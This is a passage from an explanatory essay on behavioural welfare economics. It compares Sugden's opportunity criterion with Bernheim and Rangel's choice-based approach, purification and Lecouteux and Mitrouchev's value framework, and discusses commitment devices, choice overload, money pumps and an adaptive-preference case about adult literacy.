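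Sugden concedes that P* doesn't involve an inner rational agent when it merely compares the choices that count, and that his book was unfair to call this part of the method unhelpful. But he thinks pruning does involve one, because to say that Norma chose the wrong box of fruit, an economist has to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. He doesn't mind this in Norma's case, because she was simply wrong about what was in the yellow box.

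Sugden objects to how researchers interpreted an experiment on compound interest. For people who misunderstood compound interest, the researchers trusted offers based on an asset's final payout over offers based on its growth rate. Sugden points out that investment firms commonly describe assets both ways, and he compares the two descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other. An untrained person probably doesn't calculate the final payout and then decide what it is worth to her today, so it is hard to say that her calculation went wrong. He considers it elitist to infer that people are making mistakes in their everyday decisions because they don't know the mathematics.

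Bernheim suggests a way to test whether the two descriptions deserve equal weight. Someone who knows only the growth rate might pay to learn the final payout, while someone who knows the payout might pay nothing to learn the growth rate. Those choices would be good evidence that people care about the payout, which also seems likely because they can't spend a growth rate. The test wouldn't show how anyone had reasoned about the growth rate, but it would give an economist a reason to trust one of the two offers without assuming that people have consistent preferences about everything else.

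Sunstein's response to the critique, in Sugden's rough paraphrase, is that people's errors are so obvious, and the stakes so high, that nobody needs a definition of error. That seems fair for the tourist who steps in front of a London bus, but it doesn't help with the mug example.

The critique therefore weakens some of the earlier estimates much more than others. The light-bulb experiment requires only that people can be wrong about running costs. Cutting the student's valuation of her mug to $3.12 is justified only if she has a true valuation that owning it distorts, and she may not have one. Goldin and Reck's figure for employees who choose the same way under both defaults is largely unaffected, but their figures for those who follow the default are harder to interpret. If these employees have no settled preference, the figures at best predict what they would choose if they had to make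 up their minds.

### Which value should economists give up?

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists reach different conclusions about welfare partly because they hold different values, which they often leave unstated. They distinguish three:

- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
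- Normative context-independence: the same ranking determines her welfare in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a given context is better for her in that context.

If a person's choices never depend on the context, anyone who accepts normative individualism has to accept the other two values as well. Standard welfare economics could therefore hold all three without having to choose between them. Joe's choices break this agreement. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when it is at the front and that fruit is better when that is at the front, while context-independence allows only one answer. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use these values to classify five approaches:

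| Approach | Individualism | Context-independence | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Kept | Kept where choices agree | Kept where choices agree |
| Purification to guide nudges | Intended, but doubtful | Kept | Given up |
| Estimating preferences in the laboratory | Kept | Kept | Given up |
| Sugden's opportunity approach | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Measuring pleasure and pain | Intended, but doubtful | Given up | Given up |

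Bernheim and Rangel keep all the values by not ranking options when a person's choices between them conflict. In the laboratory approach they developed, Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple experimental tasks and use the estimates to judge more complicated decisions, such as buying insurance. The last approach adds up how good or bad each moment feels to the person, using a formula that she didn't choose.

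Purification may conflict with individualism. For example, an economist could estimate that a smoker would be better off not smoking, even though she has never turned down a cigarette. Sugden's approach fits the table less well because he judges people's opportunities rather than their welfare.

One way to keep all the evidence is to treat each context as a voter and combine the votes into one ranking. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev warn that this has the same problem as combining the preferences of different people. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that meets a few mild conditions can always produce a consistent group ranking from individual ones. One of the conditions is that no single voter always gets their way. Purification violates the equivalent condition for contexts, because it always adopts the ranking from an imagined context without errors.

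Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep individualism and replace sovereignty with a weaker value, consumer autonomy. A person's choice can be taken at face value only if she knows about every irrelevant feature of the situation that influenced it. In their example, a voter supports a politician partly because the politician is all over social media, but he doesn't realise this has influenced him, so his vote fails the test. The purchases of someone who doesn't know that a supermarket is using scent to change her mood might fail it too.

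A smoker may know that a craving is driving her and wish that it weren't, so she has to accept the influence as well as know about it. On this view, an economist should spend less time estimating what people would choose without errors and more time telling them what affects their choices. People could then compare the judgements they make in different contexts and decide which influences they accept.

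SuperReasoner would seem to pass this test, since he knows that the display sways him and may be content to let it. Joe could pass too, if he learned about the display's influence, didn't mind it and took the cake. But the economist still has to judge which influences are irrelevant, and people may disagree with that judgement. For example, Smith's team has been boosting his visibility artificially. An economist might think this should count against Smith, while the voter might regard it as ordinary campaigning. Joe might also accept the display's influence in the cafeteria and reject it in front of the mirror. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest treating this as a negotiation between his different points of view, but they don't yet have a model of how he would reach an agreement.

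## What does the opportunity criterion require?

Joe's preference between cake and fruit may depend on whether he is at the counter or in front of the mirror, but he can still say whether he would like the cafeteria to sell both. Sugden bases his alternative to preference on judgements like this. He asks what Joe can recognise as being in his own interest, rather than how well off Joe is. He answers that it is in Joe's interest to have more opportunity to get whatever he turns out to want.

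Sugden proposed the idea in a working paper, *The responsibility criterion* (2003), and published it as *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) gives the fullest version. The idea remains a minority view. In *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?* (2023), Sugden told a European Commission seminar that his approach "hasn't had many takers".

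### Advice to citizens

Welfare economists usually write as if advising a benevolent planner who wants to know what is best for society. Sugden writes as a contractarian, which means he addresses citizens who might reach agreements with one another. He has to give each citizen a reason to accept a rule from their own point of view, and he doesn't combine those reasons into a single judgement about the social good.

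Sugden compares his role to a financial adviser's. Suppose a woman of 30 is choosing a pension plan. She doesn't know whether at 75 she will want to take a world cruise, pay for her own care or leave her money to a home for stray dogs. Her adviser can still tell her, without any view about what ought to matter in her life, that a larger pension is in her interest, other things being equal. In the same limited sense, Sugden tells citizens that opportunity is in their interest.

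Writing for citizens also limits which mistakes a policy can claim to correct, because the people who make them have to accept that they are mistakes. Most of us would admit that we don't read the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for new cars because, he argues, buyers neglect running costs even when a label states them. But a buyer who thinks she took proper account of the label has no reason to agree to the rules on that basis.

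Preferences are often unstable, so it may seem odd to value the opportunity to act on one that could be different tomorrow. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about one time in four. He gives the example of going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty, but he normally dislikes sweet drinks. He hesitates and buys one. He would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf.

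Sugden admits that his preference for the drink was unconsidered, but he has considered whether he wants to be free to satisfy such preferences and concluded that he does. A critic might object that wanting something is not in itself a reason for getting it. Sugden replies that a contractarian has to take people's values as they are, and that it is enough if many people value this freedom. His support for this psychological claim is mostly introspection, along with the long appeal of the idea that the customer is always right. I find the claim believable for cold drinks, but how far it extends depends on how people regard their own changes of mind.

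### The responsible agent

A man whose taste for risk depends on his mood illustrates Sugden's idea. He can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning £1,000, and later sell it back for £9. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, and £9 to the ticket when he is happy. If he buys it while unhappy and then cheers up, he sells it back and ends up £2 poorer and without a ticket.

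Economists often model such a person as two selves with different preferences. The unhappy self would like to remove the option of selling, and the happy self would like to remove the option of buying. Leaving both options open isn't best under any weighting of the two selves' interests either, because one of the two restrictions always comes out ahead.

Sugden thinks the man may want both options. He bought when he wanted to buy, and later sold when he wanted to sell. He need not blame either decision on weakness of will or on a separate self. Sugden calls such a person a responsible agent, meaning someone who identifies with his own past, present and future choices, whether or not they are consistent.

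Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, describes this attitude as delegating future decisions to one's future self. It doesn't commit the man to living by impulse, because when the time comes he may deliberate carefully, act on tastes he has spent years cultivating, or do whatever he feels like. Sugden likens the ideal to Disraeli's maxim about never complaining and never explaining, and concedes that he may have presented it too uncritically.

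For a responsible agent, an extra option can't do harm, and it has value if he might want to take it. Selling the ticket for £9 would leave him £2 poorer than if he had never bought it. He would never choose that loss over not having bought the ticket, whatever his attitude to risk. But once he owns the ticket, he can only keep it or sell it for £9. He might want to do either, so the option to sell has value.

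By the same logic, an opportunity to bind oneself in advance has no value, because the restrictions it offers have none. This is hard to accept for someone fighting an addiction. Sugden grants that some people want constraints, but he regards them as exceptions.

### Apples at $2

An economy can't be judged by whether each person separately has more options, because people compete for the same goods. If Ruth has six apples and Ben has two, no arrangement can let both of them eat all eight. Sugden instead asks whether there is any feasible combination of choices that people might all want to make together but can't. He turns this question into a formal test in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), following earlier work with McQuillin.

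Suppose Ruth also has $4 and Ben has $12, and that each of them can buy or sell apples at $2, as far as their apples and money allow. Four definitions are needed:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity set | The changes in holdings from which a person is free to choose one | Ben can gain three apples and give up $6, lose one apple and gain $2, keep what he has, and so on |
| Regime | A list of opportunity sets, one for each person | Ruth's set and Ben's set |
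| Market-clearing regime | One in which the changes that people actually choose balance | Ruth chooses to sell three apples and Ben chooses to buy three |
| Dominated option | A change that leaves a person with less money than some change in her set, and the same amount of everything else | Paying $3 for an apple that Ben can have for $2 |

A combination of changes is feasible if whatever one person gains, another gives up. A regime satisfies the Opportunity Criterion if it is market-clearing and if every feasible combination it doesn't allow includes a dominated option for at least one person.

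At $2 an apple, the regime doesn't let Ruth sell Ben one apple for $3. Ruth might like that trade, but Ben's part of it is dominated because he can already get the same apple for $2, so allowing it would add nothing he could want. A sale at $1 would likewise add nothing Ruth could want, because she can already sell the apple for $2. The same reasoning applies to any other price, any number of apples, and gifts of money, so the regime meets the criterion.

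Suppose a law bans trade. Each person's opportunity set then contains only one option, which is to keep what they have. The market clears, since nobody chooses to exchange anything. But Ruth could feasibly sell Ben an apple for $2, and neither part of that trade is dominated, because neither of them can change how many apples they have on any terms. The ban therefore fails the opportunity criterion. It also removes their opportunity to trade an apple at $3.

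The ban fails the Opportunity Criterion even if neither of them wants to trade today. It would then meet the usual standard, Pareto optimality, since no feasible change would make one of them better off by their own preferences without making the other worse off. The Opportunity Criterion is stricter because it requires a regime to offer the trades people might conceivably want, not just the ones they do want.

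The test uses very little information about Ruth and Ben. It assumes that both always prefer more money to less, but it doesn't matter whether they like apples, or like them equally on Monday and Tuesday. Their actual choices matter only for market-clearing. If Ben wanted to buy five apples at $2 and Ruth would sell only three, the regime would fail because Ben couldn't buy all the apples he chose.

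### Testing every group

The Opportunity Criterion covers only combinations that involve the whole economy. Suppose the regime first takes $2 from Ruth and gives it to Ben, then lets them trade at $2 an apple. This regime meets the criterion as long as the market clears, because any other way of dividing the apples and money would leave one of them with less money than they could have had under the regime with the same number of apples.

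The Strong Opportunity Criterion applies the same test to every group, including groups of one, using only what the members own at the start. As a group of one, Ruth could feasibly keep her six apples and $4, but this regime doesn't let her, and it gives her no option that dominates keeping them. The compulsory transfer therefore fails the strong test. Sugden calls this version the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion in *The Invisible Hand*, a chapter of the 2018 book.

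A single market-clearing price passes even the strong test, however many people and goods there are. The proof is short. Let *p*<sub>g</sub> be the price of good *g*, with the price of money set at 1, and let *q*<sub>i,g</sub> be the change in person *i*'s holdings of that good. At market prices, the net value of what person *i* gains is

*v*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub>*q*<sub>i,g</sub>.

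Take any group, and any exchange that its members could carry out among themselves. Whatever one member gains, others give up, so their values of *v* add up to zero. There are then two possibilities:

- Everyone's *v* is zero. Each member could then make his or her part of the exchange at market prices, or do better, so the regime either allows the exchange already or offers somebody an option that dominates it.
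- Somebody's *v* is negative. She would be giving up more than she gets. At market prices she could make the same changes to her other goods and keep more money, so her part of the exchange is dominated.

Either way, the group can make any exchange that all its members might want. The argument doesn't require their choices to be consistent, but it does assume that a market-clearing price exists. Sugden proves that one exists if total demand changes smoothly with prices and if people, taken together, want more money whenever the price of some other good becomes extreme. He presents these conditions as plausible generalisations about behaviour because he can't derive them from rational preferences.

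In a small economy, other regimes can also pass the strong test. Suppose Ruth can sell apples at $3 and buy them at $1, while Ben can only buy at $3 and sell at $1. If Ruth sells Ben two apples at $3, the market clears and the regime passes. The prices favour Ruth, but any different deal would be worse for one of them than what the regime offers.

If we add an exact copy of each person, one Ben could sell an apple to the other Ben for $2. Both might want this trade, because the seller would otherwise get $1 and the buyer would otherwise pay $3. The regime doesn't allow the trade, so it fails the criterion with four people even though it passed with two.

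Sugden's Opportunity Convergence Theorem generalises this example. If a regime passes the strong test no matter how many times the economy is replicated, it must be market-clearing and arbitrarily close to having a single price for each good. In a large enough economy, then, competitive markets pass the test, and any other regime that passes is very nearly a competitive market.

The opportunity criterion is useful in practice when the same thing sells at two prices. Many people who buy a new car accept expensive insurance from the dealer. Many of them would later turn down a cheaper version if the dealer hadn't offered it. An economist looking for mistakes would have to decide whether they pay too much attention to insurance in the showroom or too little at home. Sugden would instead have the regulator ask why the dealer can charge so much more than its competitors. The regulator would then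 make it easier for customers to reach other sellers, without needing to know whether buying the insurance is wise.

### Traders who profit from inconsistency

The proof doesn't show how a market reaches a single price when consumers' preferences keep changing. In the 2004 model, rational traders from outside the economy compete for profit by trading with consumers whose choices may be inconsistent. If people will sell apples for $1 in one situation and pay $3 for them in another, a trader can profit from the difference. A rival can then take the business by offering sellers a little more and charging buyers a little less. In equilibrium, everyone can trade freely at market-clearing prices, so the economy satisfies the Opportunity Criterion.

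Sugden concludes that money pumps are harmless overall in a competitive market. The stamp collector who pays ten cents for every swap would attract other dealers, who would presumably undercut one another until the fee covered only the cost of handling the stamps.

In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden describes a later model, also developed with McQuillin, in which people's tastes change over time. Everyone starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else they consume. In the first period, they give money three times as much weight as wine and expect to keep doing so. In the second period, the weights are reversed.

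| | Price of wine in period 1 | Price of wine in period 2 | Wine drunk in period 1 | Wine drunk in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traders | 1/3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Competing traders | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without traders, wine costs a third of a unit of money in the first period, when nobody wants it much, and three units in the second, when everybody does. Anyone who could buy it in the first period and sell it in the second would receive nine times what they paid. Competition between traders removes that profit by bringing both prices to one unit. Each consumer then sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys it back in the second for the same amount of money.

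Sugden gives the example of a seaside café. On Friday, he plans to spend Saturday, which is forecast to be sunny, cleaning his patio. The café's owner has also seen the forecast. She expects people like him to go to the beach on impulse, so she orders extra crab for sandwiches. When he turns up on Saturday, she has one to sell him. He doesn't think she has treated him like a child, because she has only prepared to sell him what he will want.

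The wine drinkers would have been better off without the traders according to their first-period preferences, because the high price would have kept them from drinking so much later on, but they are better off with the traders according to their second-period preferences about what to consume then. Sugden doesn't choose between these verdicts. He values the traders because they let people buy and sell when they want to.

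### How much does passing the test guarantee?

The theorems take what people own at the start as given. If Ruth owned all the apples and all the money, the only option in Ben's opportunity set would be to have none of either. The regime would still pass the strong test at a price at which Ruth was content to keep everything. Sugden acknowledges that his criterion does not address distribution. Anyone who thinks Ben should have more has to argue for it on other grounds, and Sen, who also values opportunity, would ask what Ben is actually able to do and be.

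A market can also satisfy the criterion when people are unhappy or choose badly. Ben might spend his rent money on apples he doesn't enjoy, and the market would still have given him every opportunity the criterion requires.

The opportunity criterion also does not guarantee that nobody's opportunities will shrink. If a newcomer starts buying apples and the price rises, Ben can afford fewer of them, although he never agreed to the newcomer's purchases. Sugden accepts that a market can offer everyone a wide range of opportunities only if other people's actions can expand or shrink each person's range, and he concludes that markets cannot be fair.

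This makes reforms difficult to assess, especially as the criterion only sorts regimes into those that pass and those that fail. If two towns don't trade, apples might cost $1 in one and $3 in the other. When a road opens, the price settles at $2 in both, so buyers in the cheaper town can afford less than before. In his 2021 reply to critics, Sugden suggests comparing regimes by the feasible exchanges that each group of people either can make or has no reason to want because at least one member can do better. By that measure the road increases opportunity, even though some individuals' opportunity sets shrink.

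Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes a further condition, which is that people must be able to stick to what they chose before the reform. In the cheap town, somebody who used to buy three apples would need another $3 to go on doing so, and somebody who used to sell three could pay that $3 and be no worse off than before. Because local sales and purchases matched, such payments would balance. (The strong test would have to start from what people hold after the payments, since otherwise it rules out taking anything from the sellers.)

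Bernheim and Rangel also defend competitive markets with an efficiency theorem that doesn't assume consistent consumers. But their standard, unlike Sugden's, gets easier to meet as people contradict themselves more. Suppose a law bans trade between Ruth and Ben, and that for every trade Ruth would always accept, Ben sometimes says yes and sometimes no. No trade is unambiguously better for both of them, so the outcome under the ban is efficient by Bernheim and Rangel's standard, though it fails Sugden's however often Ben changes his mind.

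Their theorem also no longer applies if an economist excludes some of Ben's purchases as mistakes. Sugden's theorem still holds because it doesn't rely on those purchases as evidence of what was good for him.

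## When does more opportunity fail to serve a person?

If Ben keeps spending his rent money on apples, he may wish that nobody would sell him any until he has paid the rent. But if sellers refused him, the market would fail Sugden's test, since Ben and a seller might both want the trade at the time. Sugden's argument for the test depends on each person being able to see more opportunity as in their own interest, and Ben apparently doesn't see it that way.

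### Wanting fewer options

A commitment device is a way for someone to restrict or penalise her own later choices. For example, a woman might agree to pay $50 if she goes to the gym fewer than eight times next month, with no reward if she succeeds. A responsible agent has no use for such a contract, because she is happy to leave next month's decisions until next month. The number of people who sign one is therefore some evidence of how many would rather restrict their later choices.

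*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a list of 14 studies of commitment devices that carry penalties. Take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%. In the pawnshop experiment, borrowers could choose a structured repayment schedule at no extra charge, and 11% did. Demand was higher in *Appointments* (2021), a study of HIV testing, where 51% of the men wanted a commitment device.

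Sugden calls the desire for constraints exceptional. Fumagalli (2022) replies in *Preferences versus opportunities* that it is far from exceptional, and the take-up figures mostly support Fumagalli. But signing a contract doesn't always show a wish to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, though it is hard to think of a self-control problem that both would solve. People with more present bias, whether actual or perceived, were hardly more likely to sign. Making people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

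These contracts can also do harm. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering them made people worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit would have produced the same change in attendance more efficiently. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment helps people who fully foresee their self-control problems but may harm those who only partly foresee them. Suppose a smoker expects that giving in to a craving will be worth $15 to her, and agrees to pay $20 for any day she smokes. If giving in turns out to be worth $30, she smokes anyway and loses the $20.

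Some people who ask for a restriction may do better with an extra option. In the HIV study, some men were offered an appointment, which they were free to miss, and 65% of them signed up. Among the men who wanted a commitment device, appointments were nearly twice as effective as the device at getting them tested, and adding the device to an appointment had almost no further effect.

Sugden's main answer is that his criterion is for judging public policy, including whether the law should hold people to restrictions they chose earlier, and not private acts of self-restraint. A competitive market won't reliably hold people to such restrictions, because firms sell ways out of constraints as readily as they sell the constraints. If a smoker pays her local shop to refuse to serve her, the next shop will still sell her cigarettes. Sugden accepts that some people can therefore bind themselves only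 if the law forbids certain voluntary sales.

A register of gamblers who have asked casinos to turn them away, enforced by fines on casinos that admit them, fails the Opportunity Criterion, because a gambler and a casino might both want the bet on any given evening. Yet it restricts only gamblers who asked for it, so a contractarian has little reason to oppose it. Sugden grants that his approach has to take account of people who really want constraints, and that the criterion may need amending for them. In 2021 he also conceded that he had perhaps been too casual in doubting that many people recognise self-control problems in themselves.

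It seems reasonable to amend the opportunity criterion with an exception for people who ask to have their own options restricted. The exception would still miss some people who might benefit, because a 2019 study cited in the pawnshop paper found that people with the most inconsistent preferences were the least likely to ask for this kind of commitment. An economist measuring welfare would worry about those people, but Sugden would need their agreement before restricting their options.

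Fumagalli thinks Sugden's explanation of why extra options are good for people applies only to responsible agents, and that many people may not identify with whatever they will choose later. Fumagalli also sees no reason to favour the self that acts over the self that plans. Sugden replies that people can take the attitude of leaving decisions to their future selves, but this doesn't show that they ought to take it.

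People can also bind themselves collectively. Sugden imagines a small town whose residents fear what a new hypermarket will do to their tastes but can't resist its range and low prices, so they might vote to keep it out and then shop there if it opened. He says that his advice is for people as shoppers and traders, and that he doesn't regard their preferences in that role as more authoritative than their votes. So even if a ban fails his criterion, that doesn't give the council a reason to ignore the vote.

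### Twenty-four jams

Having many options might leave people worse off even if they have no wish to restrict their future choices. In 2000 Iyengar and Lepper published an experiment with a tasting table in a Californian supermarket. When the table held 24 jams, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar. When it held six, 40% stopped and 30% of those bought one. So about twelve of every hundred passing shoppers bought jam when the table held six, compared with about two when it held 24.

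Later research doesn't support a general rule that more choice puts people off. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger menu was close to zero, although the results varied widely. In 2015 Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman looked for the causes of this variation and found that choice overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the decision was difficult, and when people didn't already know what they wanted. It also depended on whether people were trying to choose or just browsing.

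Sugden asks how the jam result could be typical when Wal-Mart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges. Their success is good evidence that customers don't mind large ranges in ordinary shopping, but weaker evidence about what happens when people have to consider a whole range at once, because an online shop lets its customers search and sort. Overload is most likely when people know little about any of the options, as may be true of somebody choosing between forty pension funds.

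But the pension provider could help her without removing any funds. It could show a short list first and keep the others a click away, which would leave her opportunity set unchanged. So overload is mostly an objection to how someone presents the options. If she feels she has to look at all forty anyway, the extra effort is still a burden, and Sugden's criterion doesn't include it.

### Going round in circles

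The woman choosing between three flats could fall for a money pump, as the stamp collector did. Suppose she lives in A, and a letting agent charges $300 for every move. Because she prefers each flat to the one before, she pays to move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and ends up where she started with $900 less. She chose each move and could have stopped after any of them. Sugden would again rely on competition to protect her from paying much more than the moves cost.

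Competition protects her only partly, because it removes the agent's profit but not the cost of the moves. If an agent spends $200 on a van and paperwork for each move, competition will bring the fee down to about $200, but she will still spend $600 on three moves that take her back to her first flat. Whether that money was wasted depends on whether she was glad to live in each flat for a while. If she would rather have someone stop her next time, she is in the same position as the gambler on the register.

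Confusing prices are a more serious problem for the criterion. Suppose a supplier sells identical electricity on two tariffs, one costing $50 a month and the other $60, and a household picks the more expensive one because it can't understand the price list. The household is free to choose the cheaper tariff, so its opportunity set is as large as it should be. But Sugden's proof assumes that people prefer more money to less, and in effect the household has chosen less. The proof therefore doesn't show that competition will protect this household. Suppliers might even compete by making their tariffs harder to compare.

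Bernheim raises a related objection, which Fumagalli takes up, that the opportunities people have may differ from the ones they perceive. Counting only the opportunities people have assumes the household understood the price list, but counting perceived opportunities requires evidence about what people notice and understand, which is the kind of evidence Bernheim uses to identify mistakes.

Sugden favours some regulation here. As *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* notes, the chapter on regulation in his 2018 book deals with every policy problem by expanding people's opportunities for mutually beneficial trade. Making suppliers quote prices in a common form would fit that approach, as does his example of a regulator who makes the important clauses of an insurance contract prominent. He would not stop the woman from moving flats, or require cars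 to use less fuel if buyers don't accept that they neglected running costs.

The distinction depends on whether customers would admit to a mistake. A household that saw the two tariffs side by side presumably would, while the woman might stand by all three moves. Bernheim suggests that much of behavioural welfare economics could also be rewritten as advice to citizens. Sugden agrees up to a point, but insists that an economist must first persuade people that they are liable to make the error. Bernheim's test, by contrast, allows an economist to count a choice as a mistake without the chooser's agreement. Both would probably support the same rule on the tariffs, though.

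### Adding some options and removing others

If the cafeteria adds soup to its menu, Joe keeps every option he had and gains another. Most reforms instead add some options and remove others, as when the cafeteria replaces the cake with soup. Each menu then has something the other lacks, and Sugden doesn't try to say which gives Joe more opportunity.

Counting the dishes doesn't help much, because the two menus have the same number and the cafeteria could raise the count by replacing the fruit with three nearly identical slices of cake. To say that these slices add little, an economist has to know which differences matter to people, and that brings back the preferences Sugden wanted to do without. He has considered using the preferences people might have rather than the ones they do have. But as Fumagalli points out, Sugden conceded in 1998 that this seems to require contestable ideas about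 which preferences are normal or reasonable. Sugden has since suggested accepting that opportunity can't be measured. Fumagalli objects that policymakers often have to decide which of two policies gives people more opportunity.

A reform can give everyone an extra option and leave everyone with less. Suppose two crews fish the same lake one day a week, and each catches ten boxes. The council then allows a second day. If only one crew goes out twice, it catches fourteen boxes and the other catches five. If both go out twice, the stock falls and each catches seven. Each crew does better by going out twice whatever the other does, so both go out twice and each catches seven boxes a week instead of ten.

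Sugden accepts that his argument for larger opportunity sets may not apply when people's choices affect one another in this way. The second day gives each crew an extra option, but a crew can no longer catch ten boxes once the other crew uses its second day. So even if each person gains from an extra option when everyone else's behaviour stays the same, it doesn't follow that they all gain when everyone gets it. Sugden's theorems about markets avoid this inference by testing what whole groups can achieve, but they cover people who affect one another through trade, and the crews also affect each other through the stock of fish.

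Bernheim objects that an economy can only pass or fail the market test. A dealer who overcharges by 5% and one who charges triple could both cause a failure, but a regulator would want to know which case is worse. Sugden agrees that this is a limitation and meant his extension of the test to address it. The extension compares lists of the feasible exchanges that each group can make or has no reason to want, and it counts the road between two towns as an improvement.

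The extension doesn't rank every reform that looks like an improvement. Suppose everyone has to trade apples through Ruth, who sells them at $3 and buys them at $1, then narrows her margin by selling at $2.50 and buying at $1.50. Before the change, Ben and his neighbour Sam might both have liked to trade an apple with each other for $1.20, but they couldn't. Now neither would sell at that price, because Ruth pays $1.50. Opportunity has increased for the two of them.

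But in a possible deal between all three, Ben pays $4.20 for two apples, one from Sam, who receives $1.60, and one from Ruth, who receives $2.60. Ruth had no reason to want this deal when she could sell an apple for $3. With the narrower margin, the deal is better for each of them than trading at her posted prices, yet the market doesn't offer it. The list for Ben and Sam has grown, but the list for all three has lost an exchange. Sugden's measure therefore can't rank the change as better or worse, though most regulators would welcome it.

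Bernheim also suspects that the opportunity criterion will leave too many comparisons undecided, as P* often does when every choice counts. Sugden replies that P* has gaps because people's choices conflict, whereas his criterion uses their choices only to check that the market clears. He is right, but Ruth's prices show that his criterion can have gaps even when everyone's choices are consistent.

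Crettez would make more reforms acceptable by letting people stick to what they chose before, for example by paying $3 to someone who used to buy three apples at the old price. A reform may then remove options that people had but didn't use, on the grounds that they are responsible for not choosing those options.

This is a practical answer for people with steady habits, but it works less well for people whose choices are inconsistent, the people Sugden's approach was meant for. A woman who buys three apples in some weeks and none in others would receive $3 or nothing, depending on which week the government looked at. Paying her for an average week would avoid this, but she would not always be able to afford the three apples. The original criterion didn't depend on what she happened to buy. Crettez's condition does to some extent, which allows more reforms to pass.

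### Learning to want something new

Schubert (2015) argues that people have an interest in developing their preferences as well as in acting on them. He doubts that people who are unsure what they will want later would reject every constraint, and he doesn't find Sugden's responsible agent a convincing role model. In a later paper, Malte Dold and Schubert describe this agent as "a faceless being that stumbles through life". Schubert would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences, rather than by whether they let people satisfy the ones they happen to have.

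Sugden answers that a responsible agent is free to cultivate her tastes, but he doubts that people usually want constraints in order to learn. He thinks drinkers who try to give up alcohol are more likely to be thinking about liver disease. To show that learning can't replace ordinary opportunity, he compares two shops. Most people would do their weekly shopping at a supermarket that stocks everything they normally buy, and some things they don't, rather than at a niche shop that sells only a few strange products they have never tried.

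The example shows that learning can't be the only standard, but few people would want it to be. A better question is whether learning should count alongside ordinary opportunity. Sugden thinks his criterion already covers learning, because a market that meets it lets people try anything they are willing to pay for. That is true of an unfamiliar cheese, but it is less convincing for tastes that take time to acquire. Someone who would come to love opera after five evenings, but would be bored by the first four, may never buy a ticket. She has the opportunity to go, but her present preferences give her little reason to take it.

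A city could subsidise first visits to the opera, but it would have to decide that opera is worth learning to like and that, say, darts is not. Sugden suspects that Schubert's standard is perfectionist, meaning that it treats some ways of living as better than others whatever people think of them. Sugden himself follows the economist James Buchanan and would provide public goods as far as the people who benefit are willing to share the cost. Residents could agree to share the cost of a scheme that let them try several new things. They would find it harder to agree on the value of opera, since those with the most to learn don't yet know whether they would enjoy it.

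## Where do these criteria agree with capability standards, and where do they part?

Somebody who never buys an opera ticket has had the chance to buy one, but Asha, an imaginary woman of 35, had no such chance with school. Families in the village where she grew up took their daughters out of school at eight, and she cannot read. A nearby college now offers free evening classes. She turns down a place whether a friend or a stranger offers it, before and after the harvest, and whether she has to sign up or the college has already signed her up. Given a choice between a place and $10, she takes the $10. She says she has never wanted to read and wouldn't know what to do with the skill.

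Like the woman who turns down the bicycle, Asha chooses consistently, but a lack of options may have shaped her choices. The four standards differ greatly in how they deal with that possibility.

### Asha and the evening class

P* ranks staying at home above studying, because Asha has never chosen to study when she could stay at home. Pruning does not change this ranking as long as she understands what the class offers. P* gives no direct guidance about her childhood, because her parents made that decision. An economist would have to guess what she would have chosen at eight, and few people would treat an eight-year-old's choice as decisive.

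Purification can reach a different conclusion only if she is wrong about something. Suppose she values the time and effort the course would take at $300, and thinks being able to read would be worth only $100 to her because she believes the local workshop pays people who can read no more than anyone else. If it really pays them enough to make reading worth $500 to her, an economist can correct the belief and conclude that she would be better off studying. If she already knows the wages and still says $100, there is no error to correct. Sunstein and Thaler are aware of adaptive preferences, but *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach* (Ostapiuk, 2024) finds that the idea plays no significant role in their theory.

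A purifier could go further by demanding more information. Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, compares Sunstein and Thaler's standard with John Stuart Mill's test, which ranks one pleasure above another if people who have experienced both prefer it. Asha has no experience of reading, so by this test a neighbour who learned at forty is a better judge of it than she is. If nearly all such neighbours are glad they learned, an economist might infer that Asha would be glad too.

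But that conclusion rests on other people's judgement, which only loosely fits the promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Mill also thought that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else. Asha knows what her husband would say if she went out four evenings a week, but the neighbour may not. Qizilbash doubts that anyone could have the completely informed preferences that Sunstein and Thaler's standard seems to require.

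Asha's situation satisfies Sugden's Opportunity Criterion, since she could take a free class and chooses not to. But suppose the free class closes, a private teacher charges $100 for the course, and the law forbids women to take it. If Asha has $150, the ban violates the criterion because it blocks a deal that she and the teacher could feasibly make and that she might conceivably want. This is true even though she would turn the deal down.

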